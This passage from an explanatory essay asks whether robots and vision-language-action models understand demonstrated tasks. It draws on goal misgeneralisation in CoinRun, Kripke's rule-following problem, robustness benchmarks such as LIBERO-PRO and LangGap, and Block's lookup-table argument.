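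Later work found the same problem outside toy examples. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes one cause in ordinary traffic. A car that is standing still at one moment is nearly always standing still at the next, so a policy can learn to stay put because it has stopped. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), robots that learned a reward function from people's comparisons of performances also relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons.

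Reinforcement learning can go wrong in a similar way even when the program receives the correct reward during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles competently.

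In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. One formal definition requires that the reward be low and that the behaviour be more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. The second condition excludes agents that merely act aimlessly.

In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is hard to call a mistake, since nothing in training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered.

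The behaviour of such an agent can also fit more than one account of what it has learned. The CoinRun agents might have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. The report *CoinRun* (2023) shows that a success rate can be misleading without a baseline. A standard agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline policy that did not look for the coin got it in 55.50%.

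These were small networks in simple games, and evidence about general-purpose AI systems is thinner. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only one weak positive result for goal misgeneralisation in such systems, and judged that researchers studying them use the term for several different kinds of failure.

### Ways to narrow the choice

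Every learner prefers some explanations to others before it sees any data, and these inductive biases can fix a goal when demonstrations can't. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such biases, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. GEN-1.5 may have acquired similar ones from its months of recordings of people at work, which is probably the best explanation of why it didn't put the block on the floor. But those recordings were also finite, so they too fit more than one explanation, and the learner must have some biases that didn't come from data. The yellow gem example shows that these needn't be the ones a network's designers intended.

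Choosing situations well is a more practical remedy. A single demonstration with a banana would rule out every goal that requires a brush. However, someone has to think of a rival goal before they can choose a demonstration that rules it out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for useful situations by training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In one maze game, the agent learned the right goal this way when only 1% of the available levels distinguished it from the wrong one, whereas training on randomly drawn levels failed. But calculating the shortfall requires the true reward, which a robot with only demonstrations doesn't have.

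Correction rules out rival goals that nobody thought of in advance. If the robot puts a block on the floor, someone will object, and the robot can adjust. Corrections are finite, as demonstrations are, but they come where the robot's goal differs from the person's, so they are more useful than another recording of the same sweep.

An instruction can rule out many goals at once. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses instructions to indicate which features of the scene matter, and demonstrations to help clarify vague instructions. JEDI also followed the instruction over conflicting demonstrations on a real robot, in eight of ten trials that Liang and colleagues ran with demonstrations by human hands.

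Adding a verbal instruction doesn't end the ambiguity, however. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) treats what counts as success as something the robot has to find out by looking around, since the instruction often doesn't specify it. For example, "clear the table" doesn't specify whether to remove the tablecloth. Kripke's quus problem is also about what words mean, so more words can't fully solve it.

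A robot may also learn to ignore its instructions if it can predict them from what it sees. For example, if every training scene with a block and a bowl comes with the instruction to put the block in the bowl, the robot can learn to do so with almost no use of the instruction. *APT* (2026) proves that if only a small uncertainty $\epsilon$ about the instruction remains once the robot has seen the scene, a policy that ignores the instruction can come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible training loss. The paper argues that training tends towards such a policy because it is also simpler.

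Other policies learn the wrong meaning for a word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that associated "red" with moving downwards, because the red object had always been at the bottom. When the red object was at the top, the learned movement conflicted with what the robot saw, and the robot could stall. One remedy is the training method in *LangForce* (2026), which compares a policy that gets the instruction with one that sees only the scene, and encourages actions that depend on the instruction.

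Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, relies on other people. We may say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre, but nothing about her in isolation makes this true. Critics reply that the same problem arises for the community, because something must determine which rule it is following. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Kripke's solution to machines and concludes that producing the right pattern isn't the same as following a rule, since a rule-follower takes part in a practice where others can assess her, correct her and ask for reasons. On that view, a robot that lives with people who correct it is in a better position to count as following a rule than one that a company tests once and ships, even if both move in the same way. Whether the robot would also have to care about getting things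 right is a separate question.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The fact that a robot's demonstrations also fit other goals can't by itself be a reason to deny that it has understood the right one. People learn from finite examples too, so the same reasoning would show that no child has ever learned to add. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable".

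The argument does support the more modest conclusion that children and robots alike can infer a goal from demonstrations only by drawing on what they already know or assume. We rarely notice this with other people because their knowledge and assumptions are much like ours, but we have to check what a robot knows and assumes.

Kripke's harder problem applies to robots too, even though a robot's weights determine how probable each movement is in every situation. If the block slides off the dustpan whenever the pan is wet, the robot may have tried to get the block into the bowl and failed, or it may have learned a rule that doesn't cover wet pans. Its weights would be the same either way. The slip is a mistake only if the robot has a goal that it falls short of, just as the answer 28 is a mistake only for someone who means addition. If the robot goes after the block and tries again, that is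 good evidence of such a goal, though a sceptic could always find a stranger rule that fits.

### Checking the procedure as well as the answer

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, turn Kripke's challenge into a proposal for testing language models. They argue that a high score on new questions only extends the finite list of cases that a model gets right. They also point out that people hold a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct them, whereas a test only checks a model against a fixed record of past judgments. They therefore want to test whether a model can extract a general rule, apply it to new cases and keep applying it as the cases get harder.

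In one test, a model reads a problem about a woman who has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It writes the general formula, $(a-b-c)\,d$, and then uses that formula on a problem about a laboratory's ceramic blanks. On 214 such pairs, two models of different sizes solved the new problem directly almost equally often (91.6% and 90.2%). When they had to use their own formula, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%. The larger model's score fell to 43.5% when the numbers were much bigger, although the formula had not changed.

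In another test, models had to add numbers by following a step-by-step rule they were given and writing out every step. The same larger model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it wrote the steps correctly for only 24 of those 90. It got 39% of 35-digit sums right.

The ten models were fairly small or already old by late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. A correct sum with the wrong steps is also ambiguous, because the model may have added correctly by another method and described the prescribed one badly. By Kripke's argument, no finite series of harder cases could prove that a model follows the rule. The tests are still useful because they exclude alternative rules that ordinary scores don't, such as one that works only for short numbers.

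A comparable test for a robot would keep the goal fixed and change one condition at a time, with more blocks, a deeper bowl or a heavier tool, and check whether each movement still served the goal. The sweeping robot has been tested this way only a little. Its runs with the banana and the dustpan are evidence against goals that require a brush or a sweeping movement, but they fit "put the block in the nearest hollow object" as well as they fit "put the block in the bowl". The five minutes of brushing also fit more than one goal, so if the robot did adopt the one its teachers intended, it was because its earlier training had given it biases similar to theirs.

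## Generalisation to new situations as evidence of understanding

Since no finite set of demonstrations fixes a goal, one could judge a robot's understanding by what it can do rather than by how it arrived at its goal. On the behavioural conception, understanding a task means succeeding at it across the situations in which it remains the same task. Teachers apply this standard when they set a pupil sums that weren't in the textbook. The standard allows for degrees of understanding, and anyone with a robot, a table and a few household objects can apply it.

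As a formula, the degree to which a policy $\pi$ understands a task $g$ would be

$$U(\pi,g)=\sum_{s\in S_g} w(s)\,P(\pi \text{ succeeds at } g \text{ in } s).$$

$S_g$ contains the situations in which $g$ remains the same task, and the weights $w(s)$, which add up to one, express how much each situation matters. People have to supply both. Whether the dustpan run belongs in $S_g$ depends on whether sweeping was part of the gist. The weights also affect the score. Suppose a robot can only repeat one recorded movement, and nine of ten equally weighted test situations change only the tablecloth or the wording of the instruction, while the tenth requires a different movement. The robot scores 90% without adapting to anything. If the tester gives the tenth situation half the weight, the same robot scores 50%.

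### Kinds of novelty

The table orders some changes to the sweeping task, roughly from the details of a performance to the goal itself.

| What changes | Example | What success would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The block starts 20 cm further left | The robot repeats one path through the air |
| Object | A sponge replaces the block | It responds only to the look of that block |
| Combination | The robot has to sweep the block in and then put a lid on, having learned each separately | It can only run whole demonstrated tasks |
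| Tool | A dustpan replaces the brush | It has tied the goal to one set of movements |
| Goal, in the same scene | The block should now go beside the bowl | The scene alone determines what it does |

The changes in the table aren't in order of difficulty, since many robots cope with a new-looking object but fail when a familiar one moves. Changing the goal, unlike the other changes, creates a different task, outside $S_g$. The table includes it because a robot that puts the block in the bowl no matter what anyone asks for may never have been acting on the request.

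### Why changes that call for a different action tell more

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between nuisance and counterfactual changes, a distinction that applies across this list. Nuisance changes, such as a new tablecloth, do not alter the required action, while counterfactual changes, such as swapping the positions of two objects, do.

Bayes' rule shows why the kind of change matters. Suppose a robot either replays a movement or adapts to the scene, and both possibilities seem equally likely. With a new tablecloth, both kinds of robot would succeed about 90% of the time, so a success is no evidence either way. With the block on the other side of the bowl, an adapting robot might succeed 80% of the time and a replaying one 4%. After one success, it would be twenty times as likely that the robot adapts as that it replays.

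Failure after a nuisance change is also weak evidence about whether a robot understands the task. A robot that misses the block after someone tilts its camera may have the right goal but misjudge where the block is. People who put on glasses that shift the image sideways also reach for the wrong spot at first, even though they still know what they are reaching for.

By this reasoning, the dustpan is better evidence of understanding than the banana, because the arm can push the banana much as it pushed the brush. On the behavioural conception, then, the sweeping robot showed some understanding of its task, but how much is unknown without success rates.

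A good test pairs both kinds of change, because a robot can pass all the nuisance tests by ignoring its surroundings. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, combine them in one score. $R$ measures how much a policy's output moves after edits that should make no difference, and $S$ measures how much of the required change it makes after edits that should matter. Both run from zero to one, and the score is

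$$F=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores its input has $R=0$ but also $S=0$, so it scores zero. In tests on a real robot, an irrelevant object near the camera on the robot's wrist drew the gripper away from the target in 68% of trials. Removing that camera reduced the figure to 12%, but the robot then found the object it was supposed to fetch in only 48% of trials, down from 88%.

They also tested whether the robot performed a step only when there was a reason to. After closing its gripper on an object, the robot lifted its arm in 94% of trials. When the gripper had closed on nothing, making the lift pointless, it still lifted its arm in 82%. In the successful demonstrations a lift always followed a grasp, and the robot had apparently learned this sequence without learning that lifting is useful only when the gripper is holding something.

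### New positions, objects and combinations

Much of the evidence about VLAs comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Its four widely used groups, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, each contain ten tasks, with about fifty training demonstrations per task. The standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects moved so slightly that the change is hard to see. By 2025 many VLAs succeeded in more than 90% of runs.

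That October, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes and tested three well-known VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. With objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded on the Goal tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs. When the researchers moved an object step by step, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator length units, and that of π0.5 fell to zero at roughly twice that distance.

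Individual runs showed what was going wrong. A robot asked to pick up the salad dressing grasped a tin of soup that stood in its place. When the spot was left empty, the gripper still closed there. A model that could put a bowl on the stove, and could turn the stove on, failed consistently when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, most of them nuisance changes. Some changes hurt the models more than others. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose, but only to 78.5% with a new background. Extra objects hardly affected five of the models, which suggests that they could tell the target from clutter, but success dropped sharply when the target itself moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the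 target's usual position more than what the target is.

### Do robots ignore their instructions?

Giving a robot a new goal in an unchanged scene tests whether it uses its instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction, and it did about as well as before on the Object tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the model had learned to fetch the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task. Zhou and colleagues reported that a string of random letters produced nearly the same movements as a proper instruction. These results suggested that VLAs ignore their instructions.

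Part of that evidence was faulty. Chen and colleagues point out that the released LIBERO-PRO code took each instruction from a file name. In the tests with a reworded instruction or a changed goal, the robot received the original instruction, so a robot that followed it would have failed the changed-goal test. It isn't clear whether the fault also affected the test with random letters. The table gives success rates for π0.5 after Chen and colleagues corrected the code.

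| Tasks | Unchanged | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | Goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

The correction leaves a large gap between the nuisance columns and the last two. The tasks were possible, since a simple program given the location of everything completed 90 of 100 Object runs with changed goals.

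Robots can also do well in many tests without instructions. *LangForce* trained a policy on images alone that succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy also given instructions. The image-only policy scored between 86% and 99.6% on three of the LIBERO groups, but only 9.8% on the Goal tasks, compared with 97.4% with instructions. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so 9.8% is about what a robot would get by picking a task at random. The experiment shows that most of these tests don't require instructions, but not that a robot trained with instructions ignores them.

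*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested that more directly with 59 new tasks in scenes π0.5 had been trained on, so that only the instruction differed. The success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. The model succeeded in 29.3% of runs when the instruction named a different object to move, and in none of 260 runs when the instruction named a different destination.

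Further training brought only narrow improvement. After 56 demonstrations of one new task, success on that task rose from under 4% to 90%. Training on five new tasks together with one original task gave 28% success on the new ones, but this fell to 4% when all forty original tasks were included. The model could learn what to do in response to one particular new sentence, but it didn't learn to identify the destination from a sentence.

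Models also differ in how much they use language. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller policy that starts from scratch, on 28 simulated tasks and tested them under 19 kinds of change. Rewording, deleting or replacing the instruction made almost no difference to ACT. On two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its usual success after a rewording, 72% with no instruction, 88% with an instruction for another task and 91% with random words.

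ACT scores by far the highest for robustness to language, probably because it ignores language. π0.5 loses points when it fails a task after being told to do a different one. Its success rate also falls when the instruction is only reworded, which is a real weakness, although it succeeded in only 12.6% of ordinary two-armed runs to begin with. Morgan and colleagues repeated part of the study with ACT on a real arm, where the relative effects of the changes differed from those in simulation by about 12 percentage points on average.

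### Instructions that select a familiar movement

Chen and colleagues found that changing a robot's instructions changed its behaviour, so the robot was not ignoring them. In 381 runs with π0.5, they changed an instruction or a scene, watched what the robot did, and compared its behaviour with everything in the training demonstrations.

| What the robot did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the original task | 200 | 52% |
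| Carried out another task from training | 59 | 15% |
| Joined pieces of familiar tasks | 5 | 1% |
| Did what the change required, or nearly | 101 | 27% |
| Nothing coherent | 16 | 4% |

When they altered several parts of an instruction on the Goal tasks, the robot carried out a different task from its training in 21 of 30 runs. The words had changed what it did, but not into what they asked for. Chen and colleagues call this *instruction-action binding*. The instruction selects a familiar family of movements, and the camera images then guide the details. An idealised version treats the policy as a lookup. For a new instruction $\ell$, it finds the training instruction $\ell_j$ that is closest to it,

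$$k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\, d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big),$$

and performs the movements that go with number $k(\ell)$. Here $f$ is the network's internal representation of an instruction and $d$ a distance between representations.

Tests with moved objects show that the robot still uses vision. When the target moved by 10 cm, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When the target swapped places with another object, the robot usually reached for whatever now stood in the target's old place. In nine runs the researchers did both, and each time the robot smoothly tracked the wrong object to its new position, so it could see well enough but was wrong about what to reach for.

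People judged these runs by eye, so a second person independently labelled 117 of them. The two sets of labels agreed in 91% of cases on whether the robot had fallen back on a familiar task. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, a VLA with a different design, fell back on familiar behaviour even more often, in 73% of runs.

Chen and colleagues then intervened inside the networks. The part of π0.5 that produces movements uses a stored summary of the images and the instruction. At every step, they replaced this summary with one computed from another task, without changing the scene or the instruction. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 runs with the original summary. A similar swap in GR00T-N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 runs.

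So the summary helps determine which object the robot goes for. But it contained both another instruction and a frozen image of another scene, and no run completed the substituted task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the picture. In a comparison on recorded frames from a real arm, swapping only the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of cases, while swapping only the image did so in about a fifth.

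This account explains the earlier results better than the idea that the models don't use the instruction. A blank instruction may do little harm where the scene also identifies the task. A new destination fails completely because "put the bowl on the cabinet" is still closest to some familiar sentence about a bowl. In Chen and colleagues' Spatial tasks, too, all thirty runs with a new destination kept to the original placement. However, the account describes two models after similar training, and ACT may in fact not use the instruction.

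### Demonstrations that make the scene matter

Training does not eliminate the lookup rule because the demonstrations underdetermine the policy. In the LIBERO demonstrations, each instruction goes with one narrow range of movements. A policy that chooses the movement from both the instruction *and* the scene fits the data, but so does one that chooses it from the instruction and uses the scene only for fine adjustment. More demonstrations of the same kind fit both equally well. In the real-robot tests by Liu and colleagues, eight times as many demonstrations raised success from 30% to 48%, but the paired score $F$ rose only from 0.21 to 0.25.

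Chen and colleagues therefore added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. They mirrored or shifted the simulated scenes, replayed the matching movements, and kept the runs that succeeded. They also trained on each original demonstration together with its altered version. For π0.5, average success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped positions and from 21% to 28% with changed goals.

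In one failed attempt, mirroring the Object scenes from front to back reduced success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. The main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the camera image, so scenes that required different movements looked alike. The policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and the image gave it too little information to choose the right movement.

On a real arm, the researchers kept the number of demonstrations at 400 and varied only how these were used. The robot had to put one of four objects in a box. When all the demonstrations used one layout, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with new positions. When they were spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30, and training on pairs raised that to 35.

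Training on the new demonstrations corrected only the parts of the task that they varied. When the instruction gave a new destination, the robot put the bowl in its old place in 3 of 30 runs, down from 29. When the instruction named a different object, the robot still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in its training mentioned the same black bowl, so the robot could follow them all without using the noun.

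The robot came to treat the destination as variable but the object as fixed, which counts against a simple verdict of "understands" or "doesn't understand". A child who had only ever fetched one cup might show just as little understanding of the word "cup", though most children would have learned other nouns by then.

### How far the failures reach

These results mostly describe models after heavy fine-tuning on small sets of simulated demonstrations. Chen and colleagues used 30,000 gradient steps in their controlled comparison, while GEN-1.5 used ten on its short tasks. Since GEN-1.5 improvised more with less fine-tuning, some of the rigidity may come from the fine-tuning rather than from VLAs themselves. The rigidity also appeared outside simulation, where the real arm succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials. The same tests have not been run on GEN-1.5, and its banana and dustpan runs kept the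 goal fixed.

A different kind of system does far better on the changes that the VLAs failed on. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes one in which the language model GPT-6 Astra directs a robot by writing and running commands. The model plans the steps, uses separate software to find the named objects, and uses a version of π0.5 only to pick things up. On LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions and changed goals, this system succeeded in 92.6% of runs, compared with 50% for the same version of π0.5 alone.

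The collapse is therefore not a general limit on robots. The language model can work out that "on the cabinet" means the cabinet, so π0.5 has to do only what it is good at. The system also keeps written notes from earlier attempts, so some of its success comes from practice. The part that moves the arm has no better grasp of the task than before. On the behavioural conception, it is still fair to say that the robot understands, because that conception applies to whatever succeeds or fails, which here is the whole system.

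Single models have also improved. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Success All You Need?* that π0.5 had reached 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus. But most of that benchmark tests nuisance changes, so a model can score highly on it and still fail in the ways that Chen and colleagues found in the same family of models.

### When the robot succeeds differently

Higham and colleagues found that a change in the scene could considerably alter the runs that benchmarks count as successes. With a new camera angle on the Spatial tasks, π0.5 and a newer model, VLANeXt, succeeded about equally often (69.7% and 68.0%). But successful runs of π0.5 typically took 22.5% longer than before the change, and its gripper opened and closed 37.8% more. For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2% and 2.5%. In one run that counted as a success, π0.5 dropped a bowl and picked it up again.

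Across all the models and changes in the study, conditions that lowered the success rate also tended to make the remaining successes clumsier, but the link was only moderate. A success rate therefore can't replace a description of what the robot did. If how the robot moves matters to the task, as it does when the bowl is full of soup, some of the runs counted as successes should count as failures.

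Not every such change indicates a lapse in understanding. Going back for a dropped bowl, or going after a block that has slid off a wet dustpan, is evidence of a goal. Total gripper movement does not distinguish sensible recovery from random fumbling, and Higham and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are too general to diagnose such events. Recovery should be tested separately, by having someone knock the block off the dustpan when the robot is halfway to the bowl.

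### Teaching a task or picking one out

If an instruction can work by selecting a familiar movement, so can a demonstration. The few seconds of video that GEN-1.5 receives are too short to teach a new skill, but more than enough to identify a familiar one. Choosing one task out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no answers, since $2^{10}=1024$.

Bao and colleagues mention an earlier finding about language models that points towards selection. The models used worked examples in the prompt, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", to identify the kind of task. They relied mostly on the format and the range of possible answers, and less on which answer went with which review.

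One way to investigate a robot's understanding is to test it without the demonstration. The robot directed by GPT-6 Astra could do nearly all of the tasks in LIBERO-PRO without being shown how, with a success rate of 92.6%. This rose to 96.5% when it could consult a video of each task, recorded in a different layout. The improvement is too large to attribute to chance, although the two figures come from separate sets of runs.

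The written instruction already identified the task, so the video must have added something else. Bao and colleagues divided each video into stages and let the language model retrieve a short clip when needed, for instance just before a grasp. On the long tasks this improved success by up to 12 percentage points, while a set of still frames or the whole video improved it by at most 2. Still frames are enough to recognise a task, so the clips probably helped with details such as which side to approach from. Bao and colleagues also instructed the system to watch a clip after a failure before changing its approach, and this pause may have helped regardless of what the clip showed. Clips from an unrelated task would be a good control for this.

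Another way is to alter details of the demonstration and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. JEDI usually followed the demonstrated order of steps, and the robot that received recorded forces usually matched the demonstrated pressure. Demonstrations that only identified the task would not have had this effect, so these also specified the order or the force, somewhat as a recipe for a competent cook gives the oven temperature without explaining how to use an oven.

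The distinction between teaching a robot a task and selecting from what it can already do is less sharp than it sounds. A robot that can sweep, lift and tip at any speed and in any order can combine these actions in a huge number of ways, and a demonstration that picks out a combination it has never produced teaches it something. Similarly, a plumber may need to watch for only five seconds as a colleague fits an unfamiliar valve, because she already knows about valves. We would still say that she understood what she saw.

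A demonstration that resembles a familiar task but differs from it is a good test of understanding. Suppose a model has seen thousands of objects put into bowls, and someone shows it how to sweep a block up to a bowl and stop just short of the rim. A plumber shown a comparable change to a familiar job would notice the difference. If the robot sweeps the block into the bowl, it has performed the nearest task it knew instead of the one it was shown, just as π0.5 did when given instructions.

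## Internal representation of the task

Two robots could behave identically in every situation and still work differently inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that such a difference can determine whether a system is intelligent. If he was right, even a perfect score on tests with new tools and goals would not prove that a robot understood its task.

### A table that passes every test

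Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. His counterexample is a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up each reply. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) explains how it works. Programmers first list every hour-long conversation in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

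A version for robots, with understanding in place of intelligence, has three premises:

1. A table could list a suitable movement for every series of camera images that a robot might receive in an hour.
2. For that hour, a robot using the table would behave exactly like one that understood its tasks.
3. Looking up a movement in a table requires no understanding of what the movement is for.

It follows that behaving like a robot that understands is not enough for understanding. How the robot produces its behaviour matters too.

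Block doesn't require an intelligent system's inner workings to resemble ours. He imagines Martians whose minds run on different engineering principles from ours, and thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. In later work he makes a similar point about movement, saying that the same motions could be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause.

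Nobody could build the robot's lookup table, because it would need too many entries. A camera with just 28 by 28 black-or-white pixels can produce about $10^{236}$ different images, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of those images would be noise, but the table would still be too large without them. Ten objects that can each be in 10,000 places on a workbench have about $10^{40}$ arrangements before anything moves. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot think the size of Block's table makes it irrelevant to Alan Turing's test for thinking machines, because Turing's claim was only about machines in the actual world.

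Block can accept that, since his claim is about what intelligence *is*, so the table only has to be possible in principle. The objection does show that success across a wide enough range of situations is good evidence against a table. But robot tests seldom cover such a range, and a robot can do well in them with a modest stock of stored movements, like the ones π0.5 falls back on. For robots, these small, partial tables are a more serious worry than a complete table, which is impossible in practice.

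McDermott also mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek to require that a machine be of reasonable size, so that it must compress what it stores about the world. This requirement excludes the table, but it concerns the machine's insides, so accepting it means accepting Block's conclusion.

McDermott rejects the premise that a look-up table can't understand. Instead of writing the replies by hand, one could mechanically convert a program that models a human mind into a table, much as programmers use more memory to make a program faster. If the original program had thoughts, McDermott sees no reason to deny that the faster version has them too.

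Someone with unlimited time could run GEN-1.5 on every possible input and record its movements in a table. The table would contain the results of whatever understanding GEN-1.5 has, but its rows would be unconnected, so changing one would leave the others the same. A network, by contrast, may use one representation of the bowl's position to guide the brush, the banana and the dustpan. People who hold representational accounts of understanding look for this kind of connection between cases.

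### What should be inside

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. It distinguishes three tiers of understanding and ties each to a mechanism in a network's activations, the numbers its units take on as it processes an input. The paper is about language models, so the last column below extends its account to the sweeping robot.

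| Tier | What the system connects | Mechanism | Possible equivalent in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different appearances of one thing or property | A feature, which is a direction in the space of activations | Bowls of any colour, seen from any side, activate the same feature |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Things that happen to go together, including things that change | Learned links between features, or an internal state that the network keeps up to date | The block is now on the pan, and the pan is over the bowl |
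| Principled understanding | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit, which is a small part of the network that carries out a general procedure | One procedure gets the block to the bowl with any suitable tool |

Their clearest example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

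Neel Nanda and colleagues took the network apart and found that it turned numbers into angles. To add $a$ and $b$, it gave each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where the sum runs over five values of $k$. Every cosine has a peak at the right answer. Their other peaks fall in different places, so no wrong answer scores highly on all five. A single procedure had replaced a table of 12,769 sums.

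Beckmann and Queloz describe larger models as a "motley mix" in which good and bad mechanisms run at the same time. In one language model, for instance, researchers found a circuit that handled the logic of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements sounded could outweigh it. A model can therefore contain a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding without that mechanism determining its output.

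Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a definition meant for any kind of system, human or artificial. A system $S$ understands a property $p$ of a target $T$ to the extent that:

- $S$ contains a part $M$ that works as an adequate model of some aspect of $T$;
- $M$ systematically tracks $p$ without memorising it;
- stable "bridge principles" connect the terms of $M$ to those of $T$;
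- $S$ can use $M$ to derive, at least approximately, certain properties of $p$.

In a robot, the bridge principles would include the fixed steps that turn light into pixel values and the network's output into motor commands. To define memorising, Freeborn compares the lengths of descriptions. A hypothesis $H$ compresses data $D$ if

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D),$$

where $L$ is a length in bits. In words, stating the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained takes fewer bits than listing the data. Listing every sum on the 113-hour clock takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits in one short line of code. A look-up table compresses nothing, so on this account it is the limiting case in which there is no understanding.

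Freeborn requires more than compression, because the rule "brake when the dashboard light is on" compresses a driver's behaviour very well. A model must also keep making good predictions when details that don't affect $p$ change. Most networks fall between the table and the ideal. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, they often understand parts of their subject, but through many locally reliable rules with few general principles to unite them. A robot like this might sweep blocks reliably from the left and have learned almost nothing that helps it sweep from the right.

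What a robot must represent depends largely on what it is meant to understand. It can understand where a block on a table will go when pushed without any idea of what the demonstrator wanted. To understand the demonstration, it would need a model of the task that captures whether a given outcome counts as success.

### An accurate model can leave out the point

*Beyond World Models: Rethinking Understanding in AI Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) argues that an accurate world model can fall well short of human understanding. It defines a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. The paper is unrelated to Generalist's article of a similar name.

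Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets up 641 dominoes in the input section and tips the first. Signals then run through the network, which tests one possible divisor after another. One domino on the path that would signal a divisor never falls. A world model of the dominoes could predict this and explain it by the fact that no neighbouring domino fell. The more illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about the position of any domino.

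Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics and physics. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Similarly, someone can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Niels Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

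A robot's model of the sweeping demonstration could have the same gap. It might track the brush, the block and the bowl well enough to predict every frame of the video, and explain that the block reached the bowl because the brush pushed it. It would still leave out that the person pushed the block that way because it was supposed to end up in the bowl.

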